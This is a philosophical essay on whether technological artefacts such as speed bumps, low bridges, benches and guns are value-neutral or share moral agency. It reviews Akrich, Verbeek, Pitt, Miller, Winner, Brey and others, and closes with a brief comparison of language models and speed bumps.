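Akrich describes a similar contest over solar lighting kits, which consisted of a panel, a battery and a lamp. In French Polynesia, the kits contained a regulator that cut off the current when the battery ran low, because a battery that runs too low wears out sooner. The cuts seemed arbitrary to users, who telephoned the electrician whenever the television went off in the evening. Tired of the calls, the electrician installed a fused circuit that let users bypass the regulator until morning.

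Akrich also studied lighting kits that a French government agency had promoted for use in Africa. The designers wanted a product that users couldn't damage, so they chose non-standard plugs, sealed batteries and wires of a fixed length. They left out a separate switch because people might use it to tamper with the circuit, so the only switch was on the lamp, which usually hung out of reach. Users couldn't adapt the kit to rooms of different sizes or buy new batteries and tubes outside the capital, and the contractor forbade them to call a local electrician. The kit shut out many of the people it was meant to serve, although nobody had intended this.

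An artefact can have unintended effects even when people use it exactly as the designer planned. Revolving doors keep out draughts, but they also keep out people in wheelchairs. Verbeek (2005), in *Artifacts and Attachment*, warns that anyone who looks only for what designers inscribed will miss such effects. He therefore traces an artefact's influence to three sources: the designer's choices, the users' interpretations, and effects that emerge from the technology itself. Effects of the third kind can have simple physical causes, as when a revolving door's compartments are too narrow for a wheelchair.

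### Four meanings of "shapes"

Saying that a technology shapes an action can mean that it causes the action, enables it, makes it more likely or redefines it. Each of these claims needs different evidence. If one driver brakes for a speed bump and another races over it, for example, it isn't obvious in which sense the bump shapes driving.

In the strict sense, an artefact causes a result if the result follows no matter what the user wants. The automatic seat belt comes close, and so does a Berlin lock that Latour describes, which won't release the key until the tenant has turned it to relock the door. But a tenant can still turn the key while the door stands open. If people behave differently with the same artefact, it doesn't cause their behaviour in this sense.

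The claim that artefacts enable actions is weaker, and it allows for differences between users, because an artefact can make an action possible without making anyone want to do it. Akrich found that youth groups in rural Senegal rented out generators that the authorities had bought for them. The fuel tank made this easy because it separated the price of the generator from the cost of running it, which customers could pay. A solar panel has no equivalent way to measure use. Yet teachers in one village who needed light for evening classes never considered renting a generator.

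The claim that an artefact makes an action more likely is about a group, so one driver's response to a speed bump can neither prove nor refute it. The evidence has to be a comparison, such as average speeds on the same street before and after the council built the bump. Latour and Verbeek offer no such figures for their examples, though the claim is easy to believe of speed bumps and much less certain of microwaves.

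An artefact redefines an action when it changes what people are trying to do or what their action counts as. Akrich's best example is the electricity network in the Ivory Coast. Village elders had allotted land according to need, but the authorities would extend the network only to villages that permanently divided their land into private and public property. Villagers who agreed dealt with the electricity company as individual owners, and in some new towns people also paid local taxes through their electricity bills. Using electricity thus became part of being a citizen. This also required a change in property rights, and villages could refuse the terms.

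Claims about redefinition are the most interesting for human agency, but also the easiest to make too loosely. Verbeek suggests in one place that a microwave leads to solitary instant meals, and in another that it invites more complex cooking. Both may be true of different households. But if every change in how people eat counts as the microwave's influence, the claim is uninformative unless it comes with a prediction of which households will change, and in what direction.

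How drivers behave at a speed bump can't settle such claims either. In Latour's example, the chancellor watching from the window can't tell whether drivers slow down to protect the students or their own suspension. The difference could show on streets without bumps. If the bump has replaced drivers' concern for other people, they may drive faster there than they did before the campus had any bumps. If it has only added a second reason to slow down, they should drive there much as they always did. Latour's example leaves both possibilities open, but a researcher could distinguish them by measuring speeds on the streets nearby.

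## Whether artefacts can carry values

Evidence that artefacts influence people is not enough to refute the neutrality thesis. Someone can accept that speed bumps change how people drive and still give the credit to the council that installed them. A fallen tree also affects traffic, but people don't attribute values to it. A critic of the thesis must therefore show that an artefact can itself carry a value, and explain what that means.

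Many people assume that artefacts cannot carry values, but few philosophers have argued for this view at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, who published a defence in 2014 and endorses the slogan that guns don't kill, people do.

### Pitt's argument

Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs Pitt's argument in three steps:

1. If artefacts carry values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
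2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts carry no values, or carry them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt allows for a "trivial sense" because he grants that engineers make value judgements. Suppose builders can cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or by a cheaper, newer one. How much evidence of safety they demand before switching depends on how much they care about safety and cost. But every human decision involves values in this way, so Pitt thinks we learn nothing special about ceilings from this.

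To support the second step, Pitt challenges critics who say that a planner built racism into a set of low road bridges near New York. He imagines the blueprint of one bridge and asks the critics to point to the value. If they point to the arrow that marks the bridge's height, he replies that the height is a number, like the depth of the roadbed, and asks why only one of the two should count as a value. On the bridge itself he sees stone and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. Pitt is willing to suppose that the planner was racist, but he thinks the racism was in the planner's mind and not in the bridge.

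Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, distinguish this challenge from Pitt's other argument that an artefact would have too many values. Pitt's example is his university's football stadium, which brings prestige to the president and offers players a route to a professional career, while other people think a university shouldn't have a stadium. He thinks it would be arbitrary to pick one of these attitudes as the stadium's own value. He says he is mainly defending the weaker claim that even if artefacts do embody human values, they embody so many that saying so conveys nothing significant.

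### Do values have to be identifiable?

Miller rejects both premises. He traces the demand for identifiable values partly to Pitt's definition of a value. Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, where the endorsement motivates action. Artefacts such as bridges don't endorse anything, so this comes close to ruling out values in artefacts by definition. Costa and Andrade make the same complaint, and note that Pitt had said he didn't want to win the argument that way.

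Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. A person can value the beauty of mathematics, for example, without being motivated to do mathematics. This definition leaves open whether a material object can embody a value. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, makes a simpler correction by distinguishing a value, such as fairness or loyalty, from people's endorsement of it.

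Changing the definition allows artefacts to carry values, but it doesn't show that they could carry values no one can identify. Miller's best attempt to show this is the argument that some values are effective because hardly anyone notices them. A city that openly banned homeless people from its benches might face protests, but high bars between the seats keep people from lying down, and most passers-by never think about why the bars are there.

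This is an important observation about politics, but Heyndels is right that it doesn't refute the premise, because somebody may still be able to find a value that most people overlook. A programmer could read a social media platform's code to learn whether it boosts the owner's posts, even though most users couldn't. Miller himself says that designers and historians can identify values that others miss. A counterexample would have to be a value that nobody could ever detect, and it is hard to see what reason anyone would have to believe in it. Pitt's first premise therefore seems safe, provided that "identifiable" means identifiable by someone with the relevant knowledge.

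### How to find a value in an artefact

The argument then depends on the second premise. Miller points out that designers sometimes write their values down. The design documents for a computer game that teaches girls to program, for example, name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Pitt could reply that the documents record the designers' values and that the game is still only software.

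Miller's more useful proposal is that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. He presents this as a sufficient condition, so an artefact that fails it might still embody a value.

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, illustrate how an artefact can embody value by contrasting a sea dike with a knife. A knife's function is to cut, which is distinct from any good or harm that results. A dike's function is to protect people from flooding, which is hardly distinct from keeping them safe. They call the dike's value "final" because it is more than a means to another value, and "extrinsic" because the dike has it only in relation to people. They also require that the value depend on the artefact's physical properties.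 A rare stamp may be valuable, but it doesn't embody value through its rarity, because rarity is not a physical property.

The dike meets Miller's condition too, since nobody would pile up so much earth along a coast except to keep the sea out. It also suggests an answer to Pitt's question about blueprints. Critics can tell which numbers matter morally by asking what each one is for. The drawing gives a dike's height only as a number, but an engineer can say which flood level that height is meant to withstand.

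Pitt might object that this looks beyond the physical object. Heyndels replies that nobody can describe an artefact without looking beyond it. People make artefacts to do something, which they can do well or badly. Nobody could tell from a list of physical properties alone that a hammer was a bad hammer. Pitt looks for values among weights and colours, but he wouldn't find functions there either, and hardly anyone doubts that hammers have a function.

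Researchers regularly identify functions from evidence. Biologists work out what organs do, and historians use records to establish what a builder wanted. Sociologists also find functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole strengthening a group's identity. Users can also give an artefact a new function. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite to kill people, but armies used it for that. Heyndels argues that an artefact embodies a moral value when its original function and most of its later uses deserve the same moral judgement, whether good, as with a sea dike, or evil, as with the gas chambers of the Holocaust.

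The step from functions to values needs more defence than Heyndels gives it. Evidence can establish that a dike protects people from floods and that its builders ranked safety above the cost of the earthworks, but evidence of this kind cannot establish that safety is good. The gap is easy to miss with dikes because everyone agrees that it is. The same gap exists for human conduct. A witness can report that one person hit another, and perhaps why, but cannot observe that it was wrong. Nobody concludes from this that assault is morally neutral, although actions would fail the test Pitt sets for artefacts.

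Other critics of neutrality appeal to the experience of using an artefact. Verbeek argues that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman, much as Latour argued that a gun can change its holder's goal. Miller sympathises with this approach but warns that people's experiences differ. He carried an M-16 rifle during about three years of compulsory military service, in a non-combat role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it.

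Both reports may be accurate, because the prospect of using a rifle in a non-combat job is very different from that of using a gun on a dangerous street. If so, neither man's experience can show what guns do to people in general. Miller's condition has the advantage that other people can check an artefact's functions and features for themselves.

### Robert Moses's bridges

The low bridges in Pitt's challenge come from the best-known essay on this subject, Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner wrote that about two hundred overpasses on Long Island, just east of New York City, were unusually low because Robert Moses had them built to discourage buses on his parkways. Moses directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to Winner, the bridges would keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from Jones Beach,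 while white families with cars could drive there. If Winner was right, Moses built his prejudice into structures that would outlast him.

Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that Caro's version depended on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro that Moses ordered bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled noticing a low bridge and measuring a clearance of eleven feet at the kerb. Of the two, only Shapiro was in a position to know why the bridges were low.

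Joerges gives several reasons to doubt the story. American parkways generally excluded buses and trucks, because planners had conceived them in the nineteenth century as long parks for pleasure driving. The one exception he found was the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses only after a long debate. Moses therefore didn't need low bridges to keep buses out, and higher ones would have cost much more.

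People could also reach the coast without the parkways. Long Island already had a railway and a fairly dense network of ordinary roads when Moses began building the parkways in 1924. Jones Beach nevertheless remained mostly white, and Joerges thinks Black families had many reasons to go elsewhere. Moses himself wrote in 1951 that the 80-cent one-way fare was a major deterrent and sent low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island. Joerges still calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and says he shared the structural racism of practically the whole East Coast establishment.

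Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied to Joerges in the same issue of the journal. They printed a bus timetable as evidence against Winner's story, and had discussed with the editor whether to publish it alone as a refutation. But they doubted that a correction like Joerges's could settle the matter. Woolgar had complained in 1991 that Winner presented one contestable effect of the bridges as definite. The timetable can show that buses ran, but not what Moses wanted in the 1920s.

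The claim that the bridges kept Black people from the beach has been weakened most, because there were other routes and other obstacles. The claim about Moses's intention is unproven but not disproved. Joerges calls the story "counterfactual", but he doesn't show that Shapiro was wrong about his instructions. A planner who wanted to exclude buses permanently might have wanted low bridges as well as a ban, because a later official could repeal the ban much more easily than raise two hundred bridges.

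On this evidence, the bridges don't meet Miller's condition. Excluding people because they are poor or Black would be a value-laden function, but low bridges weren't necessary for it while the ban was in force, and their lower cost is another reasonable justification for them. Miller accepts Winner's account for the sake of argument. His condition doesn't depend on the bridges, but they are a poor example of it.

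The historical dispute matters less to the argument with Pitt, who was willing to grant the racist intention but still denied that the bridges contained it. Heyndels points out that Pitt's thesis is about what artefacts *can* embody, so an invented counterexample would be enough to refute it. This is logically correct, but an invented bridge will persuade only people who already think such a bridge would embody racism.

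Even if Moses had no racist intention, an eleven-foot clearance would stop a tall bus. If the authorities lifted the ban tomorrow, the bridges would still favour people with cars. In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) objects that if values depend on what designers intended, they are hard to know and can never change. He looks instead at an artefact's "affordances", the actions it makes likelier in given circumstances. If bus companies bought lower buses, for instance, the bridges would no longer favour drivers, so the value they embody could change.

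But a fallen tree across the parkway also makes some actions more likely than others, so an account of values in artefacts has to explain how the bridge differs from the tree. The best explanation is probably that people are responsible for the bridge, since they chose its height, maintain it, and could replace it. A fallen tree would also start to look like the result of a policy if a highway department left it in place for forty years because it kept buses out.

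### Benches, refrigerators and cameras

City benches are a better test of Miller's condition, because people can still inspect them and question the officials who buy them. High bars between the seats are effective at preventing homeless people from sleeping there, which is a value-laden function. It is harder to decide whether the bars have another reasonable justification. Costa and Andrade note that designers don't always have homeless people in mind and may choose a shape because it looks attractive. Armrests can also help older people stand up.

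The details of a bench can often decide the question. Someone who needs help standing can use an armrest at the end of the bench, so that need doesn't explain a bar in the middle that is too high to push down on. Metal spikes on a ledge have no such second use, and they easily meet the condition. An ordinary armrest doesn't meet it, even if a city official chose it specifically to stop people from sleeping.

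This is a weakness in the condition, because a designer who wants to hide a purpose can choose a feature that also serves a respectable one. The condition will then miss the unnoticed values, which Miller considers the most effective. An investigator would need other evidence, such as the city's purchasing records or complaints that led to the new benches.

The essay *On Guns and other Devices* gives an example with a clearer history. Scientists discovered that the gas used in refrigerators damaged the ozone layer, and an international treaty required manufacturers to replace it. The new gas meets Miller's condition because its function is to cool food without destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers adopted it for that reason. Anyone can identify the gas with a chemical test and read the reason for the change in the treaty.

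The same essay argues that guns favoured equality and swords favoured aristocracy, because an untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai, and that Japan's Tokugawa rulers suppressed guns for this reason. This example is less reliable, because a review by Conrad Totman, which Joerges cites, found no good historical evidence for either the motive or the outcome.

Miller acknowledges that some of the most serious cases don't meet his condition. In 2009 two users posted a video of a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Colour film had a similar fault. Its pigments captured light skin well and dark skin badly, and laboratories calibrated their prints with a photograph of a white woman. Nobody needed these features in order to exclude Black customers, and probably nobody intended to exclude them. Miller thinks the products reveal their makers'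 unspoken assumptions about who the customers would be.

Pitt responded to a related case in 2023 by arguing that the bias in facial recognition programs comes from the programmers, who trained them with biased instructions and data. Costa and Andrade reply that a program can treat people unfairly even if its programmers had no bias. This seems right, because a team might train a program in good faith on the photographs it could get, and the program could still fail on faces that were rare among them. An investigator would have to test the program to find the fault, because interviews with the team might reveal nothing.

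Heyndels would say that such a program has a harmful function that nobody intended, since it contributes to a wider system of inequality. But he admits that this notion of function is extremely inclusive, since even a water bottle on someone's desk contributes to its owner's health, their sports club and the global economy. It would be clearer to say that the program has an unfair effect that its makers should have checked for. That is enough to justify criticising its design, whether or not anyone calls the effect a value.

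### Is the claim trivial?

Pitt could accept all these examples and still say they only illustrate the familiar point that people make decisions for reasons. Miller answers that values in artefacts are different because they last. The New York subway has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms. Its builders could have made it accessible to people with disabilities, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system and moving water, power and communication lines.

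Longevity alone doesn't give an artefact a moral value. Miller mentions a home computer from the 1980s that was still controlling the air conditioning in nineteen Michigan schools in 2015, because a replacement would have cost at least $1.5 million. How long the computer lasted has no bearing on right and wrong. Miller concedes that laws and customs can last for a long time too.

The subway is still a good answer to Pitt. New Yorkers may now care much more about disabled passengers than the people who built the stations did, but the stairs are still there. Old priorities can stay in place after people change their minds, until somebody pays for new construction, and we would not learn this just from knowing that all decisions involve values.

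Pitt's argument that an artefact has too many values is also weaker than it looks. Miller replies that a stadium's physical features limit how people can plausibly interpret it. A university that didn't care about football might have put up a dozen shabby benches instead. Costa and Andrade add that people's reasons for building or admiring an artefact are different from its function. An engineer may join a fighter-jet project for the salary and a visitor may admire the jet's shape, but neither reason changes what the jet is for. This reply works best for artefacts with a narrow function. A stadium can serve sport, prestige and income at once, and there may be no correct answer about which matters most.

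### What a defender of neutrality can still hold

A defender of neutrality can say that many artefacts are neutral, and most critics would agree. Heyndels argues only that some artefacts embody moral values, and Kroes and van de Poel separate a knife's function from the good or harm it does. Heyndels mentions a more ambitious defence, that every artefact embodies conflicting values that cancel out. He doubts that such a calculation makes sense, and it is hard to imagine what value would cancel out the one embodied in spikes on a ledge.

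A defender can also insist that values always belong to people. On this view, the height of a dike is evidence of what its builders cared about, but the dike doesn't contain their values. Miller's condition is compatible with this view, because it specifies when an artefact "may be said to" embody a value without explaining what embodying is. Heyndels himself traces the values in artefacts to human intentions or culpable ignorance, and thinks people should bear the responsibility.

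Miller believes that whether we describe artefacts as neutral or as embodying values has practical consequences. He uses Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps to argue this. The furnaces there had extra chambers to speed up cremation, and they didn't keep different people's ashes apart because there would be no funerals. Miller says that if such furnaces were neutral, an engineer would have to weigh their possible good uses against the bad ones before refusing to build them, but that the engineer has a stronger reason to refuse if they embody evil.

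But someone who thinks the furnaces are neutral can condemn their construction just as firmly. The engineers knew what the furnaces were for, so building them was taking part in murder, whatever other uses the furnaces could have had. Miller is more convincing about how the idea of neutrality can affect people at work. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their tasks, and that the apparent neutrality of technology left them without scruples. His account shows that the idea can be dangerous, but not that it is false.

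Defenders of the neutrality thesis can't easily keep its second half, the claim that only the uses of artefacts are good or bad. When spikes stop someone from sleeping on a ledge, no user has done anything wrong, and the person affected is the one who can't use the ledge. Defenders who want to criticise the spikes have to blame the people who designed, bought and installed them. They can still hold that values are in people's minds, but they must accept that an artefact's design can deserve moral criticism before anybody uses it.

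## Whether agency and responsibility are shared with artefacts

A council can deserve praise or blame for installing a speed bump. Some philosophers think the bump itself shares in moral agency, because it does work that a police officer would otherwise do. This claim is hard to judge because "agency" can mean at least four things.

In a broad sense, an agent is anything that makes a difference to an outcome, as a storm does when it sinks a ship. In a narrower sense, an agent has intentions, like a dog that scratches at the door to get out. The word can also mean something open to moral assessment, such as a law that people call unjust even though it has no intentions. Finally, an agent may be someone who is responsible, whom others can ask for a justification and blame if there isn't one. A healthy adult is an agent in all four senses, which is probably why people seldom separate them.

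Philosophers usually reserve the term "moral agent" for beings that can be responsible. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, lists three features of a moral agent: it can reason about right and wrong and act accordingly, others expect it to behave morally, and it is responsible for what it does.

### Verbeek's argument

Verbeek starts from two common requirements for moral agency, intentions and enough freedom to carry them out. He argues that artefacts have a part in both.

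Verbeek has already claimed that artefacts direct what people perceive and do. He argues that they do more than pass on their designers' intentions, as a sceptic might claim, because they often have effects that nobody planned. People used the first cars, which went at only 15 kilometres an hour, for sport and to treat lung disease, believing that driving at that speed produced healthy "thin air". Verbeek also thinks mobile phones led young people to make fewer appointments with one another, which the phones' designers didn't intend. He concludes that intentionality is distributed over people and artefacts.

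Freedom is a harder case, because Verbeek grants that it requires a mind and that artefacts don't have one. But he points out that human freedom is never absolute. A driver's choice of speed, for example, depends on the engine, the layout of the road and any speed cameras. He therefore locates both freedom and moral agency in the combination of person and artefact.

Verbeek rejects the idea of a human "prime mover" whose intention comes first and sets everything else going. Aaron Smith had argued in 2003 that this person may be hard to find in a complicated situation but is always there. Verbeek answers that people form their intentions in dealing with technology. He attributes agency in a shooting to the shooter and the gun together, but says this doesn't deny the importance of human responsibility.

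Verbeek's examples don't establish that intentions are distributed between people and artefacts. An effect that nobody intended isn't evidence that the phone has an intention of its own. Illies and Meijers, in *Artefacts, Agency, and Action Schemes* (2014), point out that politicians also fail to foresee how people will respond to their laws. Human behaviour is complicated enough to explain why the effects of both technologies and laws surprise us.

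His point about the prime mover is better. Expectant parents couldn't intend to act on a scan before scans existed, so some intentions do depend on technology. But an intention can depend on a thing and still belong only to a person. Someone who decides to bake bread after reading a recipe wouldn't otherwise have had that intention, but the cookbook doesn't have intentions.

Verbeek also writes that humans and technologies no longer exist separately, since each helps to shape the other. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) reply that many people's moral opinions depend partly on what the Pope says, yet nobody concludes that these people and the Pope don't exist separately.

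### Artefacts that change people's options

Illies and Meijers take an intermediate position. They reserve moral agency for people but think artefacts are still morally relevant. They propose looking at a person's "action scheme", the set of actions open to that person in a situation, each more or less attractive. A mobile phone adds options to the set. A speed bump leaves speeding in the set but makes it less attractive to most drivers. They imagine an exception, a woman who hates her husband and accelerates towards the bump to ruin his car.

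*How artefacts influence our actions* (2013) offers a similar account, in which facts about an artefact alter people's reasons for acting. This helps explain why artefacts sometimes fail to have the effect their designers expected. The angry wife, for example, has a reason to speed up because she knows what the bump will do to the car.

On this view, drivers are responsible for how they drive, and whoever installed the speed bump has a "second-order responsibility" for changing the drivers' options. For example, according to Illies and Meijers, many people left energy-saving light bulbs on for longer because the light had become cheap. Designers who had considered people's options might have made a bulb that switches itself off in an empty room.

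Illies and Meijers wrote in 2009 that one situation is morally better than another if it contains a good option that the other lacks. Peterson and Spahn object that an option can't improve a situation if nobody takes it. If the Nazis had also possessed a less harmful gas than the one they used in the death camps, but had never used it, Peterson and Spahn think it would be absurd to say that the unused gas made anything better. In their view, only actions can be right or wrong, not sets of possible actions.

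Illies and Meijers reply with the case of someone in a trolley with failing brakes, who will kill people whatever she does. This seems morally worse than having a third option that kills nobody. Both examples are persuasive, and they probably differ in what we know about the choice. The milder gas makes no difference because we know that the killers ignored it. Designers have to decide which options to offer before anyone has chosen, so it is reasonable for them to judge the options in their own right.

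Peterson and Spahn also object that a new volcanic island changes a sailor's options as much as a faster yacht does. Illies and Meijers accept this, but say that responsibility arises only where somebody's intentional action led to the change.

### The weak neutrality thesis

Peterson and Spahn defend the "weak neutrality thesis", which holds that artefacts are never moral agents and are never responsible for their effects, but can affect the moral evaluation of an action. They imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, intending to set off an atomic bomb. Ten million people die if the bomb is there, but nobody is hurt if the suitcase is empty. The terrorist's intention is the same in both cases, so anyone who thinks that consequences matter at all must judge the two actions differently because of the bomb. Peterson and Spahn therefore reject a "strong" neutrality thesis, on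 which artefacts never affect moral evaluation.

The weak thesis is true of rocks as well as artefacts. Someone who pushes at a boulder above a village does something worse if the boulder is loose than if it is part of the cliff. So the thesis doesn't distinguish artefacts from natural objects, which is the fault Peterson and Spahn found with Illies and Meijers. Peterson and Spahn also conclude that artefacts have at most instrumental value, but the suitcase example doesn't establish that. Pitt's neutrality thesis was about values, and someone can reject it while accepting everything Peterson and Spahn say about agency. For example, spikes on a ledge might embody contempt for homeless people without being responsible for anything.

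### The symposium on *Moralizing Technology*

Verbeek developed his position in *Moralizing Technology* (2011). *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) quotes the book's aim of developing "a notion of moral agency that does include material entities". *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* (Selinger, 2012) introduced a journal symposium on the book, with commentaries by Martin Peterson, Ibo van de Poel and Don Ihde and a reply by Verbeek.

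Verbeek wrote that binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners share in intentionality because they help to shape people's experiences. Peterson rewrote the passage with mountains in place of the technologies. Climbing the Matterhorn also gives people experiences they couldn't have otherwise, but nobody thinks the mountain has a morally relevant kind of intentionality. Unlike mountains, thermometers are made on purpose, but Peterson replied that Verbeek's criterion doesn't mention this, and that people's intentions don't spread to the things they make.

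Peterson also objected that Verbeek seems to need two moral agents for one shot, the shooter and the shooter-with-gun. A bank and its chairman can both be agents, but they are normally responsible for different things. Verbeek recommends virtue ethics, which is about how to live, but Peterson pointed out that a combination of a person and a gun doesn't have a life to lead.

Van de Poel objected that if a person and a technology have agency in combination, the technology doesn't necessarily have agency itself. A person can think, but it doesn't follow that the person's leg can. He also thought that Verbeek had set up a false choice between calling technologies moral agents and ignoring their moral importance. Laws and social structures influence behaviour, and people judge them morally without calling them agents.

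In his reply, "The Irony of Humanism", Verbeek compared the resistance to his view with the wounded pride that Freud thought people felt at the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin. He denied ever claiming that things are moral agents. He wrote that things don't have moral agency and "neither do humans", because morality can't be located exclusively in either. The irony is that humanists separate people from things to protect human responsibility, and then overlook influences for which people could take responsibility. Nobody developed ultrasound to change decisions about abortion, so its developers' intentions can't fully explain how it changed them.

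Verbeek repeated in 2014 that technologies can be involved in moral agency without being moral agents. Illies and Meijers had objected that moral agency also requires a capacity for moral reasoning. Verbeek answered that this capacity, too, arises from the interaction between people and things.

The comparison with Freud doesn't help Verbeek, since people can resent false claims too. By denying that things are moral agents, he answers van de Poel's example of the leg. But he doesn't answer Peterson's example of the mountain, because he now says that technologies help to shape moral intentions, and mountains can do that too. For example, a climber who must decide whether to leave an injured companion faces a choice that the mountain helped to create.

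Verbeek briefly mentions a better answer. People who understand what ultrasound does can redesign the technology or the practices around it, but nobody can redesign the Matterhorn. This is a moral difference between artefacts and mountains. But it depends on what people can do and be held responsible for, so a humanist could accept it without changing their position.

In *Which Came First, the Doer or the Deed?* (2014), Hanson goes further than Verbeek, arguing that the doer consists of everything the deed required and that all of it shares moral as well as causal responsibility. The doer must include a rational human being, so a toilet that overflows by itself is not morally responsible for the water damage. Hanson's position is more consistent than Verbeek's but harder to believe. A gun cannot give reasons for what it does, and if its share of responsibility reduced the shooter's, everyone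 who committed murder with a gun would have a partial excuse.

### Brey's moral factors

Brey treats the dispute as a question of which concepts are most useful. He credits philosophers who call artefacts moral agents with noticing something that ethics had neglected, but he thinks the term hides an important difference between artefacts and people. Others can argue with a neighbour who drives too fast, or plead or threaten, but they can change a speed bump's effect on traffic only by rebuilding it or digging it up.

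Brey also discusses Powers and Johnson's proposal that a speed bump is an agent and a pothole isn't, because only the bump has the function of slowing cars. He agrees that the two objects differ in this way, but says the bump, which has no beliefs or desires, gets its function from the designers and traffic controllers who intended it to slow cars.

He suggests calling the bump a "moral factor", meaning anything in an arrangement of people and things that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. If the goal is safe driving, a speed bump is positive and intentional, while a pothole that happens to slow cars is positive but accidental. Oil poured on the road to cause crashes is negative and intentional.

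Brey calls the study of these arrangements "structural ethics", and he wants it to supplement the ethics of individual conduct. For example, to find out whether a camera system protects privacy, an investigator would examine the software, the operators and their rules, and who can enter the room with the screens. The investigator could then recommend changing any of these, but only the people involved would bear responsibility.

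The term "moral factor" is too broad to be very informative by itself. Brey's distinction between intentional and accidental factors is more useful, and the Matterhorn fits sensibly among the accidental ones. But listing factors doesn't settle how to divide the blame between an operator who broke the rules and a manager who bought software that made breaking them easy.

### Words, facts and duties

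The positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests:

| | Do artefacts make a difference? | Do they have intentions? | Are they open to moral assessment? | Are they responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verbeek** | Yes | Only as part of a combination with people | Yes | No |
| **Illies and Meijers** | Yes, by changing people's options | No | Yes, through the options they create | No |
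| **Peterson and Spahn** | Yes | No | Only as means, though they affect how we judge actions | No |
| **Brey** | Yes | No, though people's intentions give them a purpose | Yes, as parts of an arrangement | No |
| **Hanson** | Yes | Only as part of a combination with people | Yes, as part of the combination | Yes, jointly with people |

A disagreement is probably about words if both sides expect the same events and would give the same advice. Everyone in this debate accepts that speed bumps slow cars and have no minds, so whether a bump has "intentionality" is mostly a question about words. The same is true of Peterson and Spahn's complaint that technologies are passive and only their designers and inventors are active.

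How far people's purposes depend on the technologies around them is an empirical question, which researchers could investigate by comparing what people want before and after they start using a device. Verbeek expects a deeper dependence than his critics do, and he could be right even if "distributed agency" is a poor name for it.

Hanson's disagreement with the others is about duties, since it affects how much a shooter has to answer for. Second-order responsibility may not add a duty, though it sounds as if it does. Peterson and Spahn argue that creating options for other people is itself an action, for which the creator is responsible in the ordinary way. If so, they can agree with Illies and Meijers that the makers of light bulbs should think about how people will use them, and disagree only about what to call that responsibility.

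### Freedom as a relation to influences

If influence destroyed freedom, nobody who lives among machines could be responsible for what they do. Critics of speed limiters in cars fear that the devices threaten drivers' freedom, but Verbeek answers that fast cars, wide roads and gentle bends already encourage drivers to speed. He therefore distinguishes autonomy, the absence of outside influence, from freedom, which he defines as the ability to relate to the things that influence us.

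He takes this idea from Michel Foucault's late work on sexual ethics in ancient Greece and Rome. According to Foucault, people accepted that they had strong desires and practised shaping them, so that the desires didn't rule them. Prohibitions were a smaller part of this ethics. Foucault asked what part of themselves people worked on, what made them feel obliged to do so, which exercises they used and what kind of person they hoped to become.

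Verbeek asks the same questions about life with technology. For example, a driver might notice that they now judge every trip by the minute, and realise that the navigation screen makes them feel obliged to hurry. They might decide to work on this habit by hiding the arrival time or walking to places nearby, hoping to become someone who has time to stop and talk.

Peterson called this account of freedom "Newspeak", after the official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because it changes the meaning of "freedom". His criticism goes too far, since people ordinarily call a decision free even if a friend's advice influenced it, as long as they could think about the advice and reject it. Van de Poel, who doubts that artefacts have agency, finds the account convincing for human beings. But the account undermines Verbeek's claim that freedom belongs to people and artefacts together,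 because only the person can reflect on the influence and respond to it.

The account is hardest to apply to people who can't see an influence or can't refuse it. Verbeek admits that most mediation happens before people reflect on it, and that nobody can escape mediation when making moral decisions.

A passenger in a wheelchair can see exactly how the subway's stairs affect them, and can protest or plan another route. They have a relation to the stairs in Verbeek's sense, but they still can't reach the platform. *Shaping the self. Interacting with technology* adds that people always shape themselves within relations of power, and that a regime of surveillance largely makes them into subjects of surveillance. Coming to terms with an obstacle isn't enough to make someone free, so Verbeek's account needs some of the older idea of freedom, on which removing the obstacle also makes people freer.

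Other influences are easy to refuse but hard to see. Suppose an online shop charges more to customers with expensive phones. A customer who doesn't know this can't take any attitude towards it, so on Verbeek's definition they aren't free in relation to it, even though they could easily use another shop. This seems right, and it suggests telling the customer as a remedy.

Someone who can neither see nor refuse an influence isn't free in relation to it on either account, and is less to blame for what they do because of it. The people who arranged the influence, or should have noticed it, may be to blame instead, but hardly anyone would blame the shop's pricing software.

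### Speed bumps and language models

Nobody should blame a speed bump, but this is less obvious for a language model that makes plans and carries them out. Both have agency in the sense that they make a difference to outcomes. The model's effects are more varied, because it can take steps that nobody listed in advance, but a storm's effects are varied too. In this sense of agency, the model and the speed bump differ only in degree.

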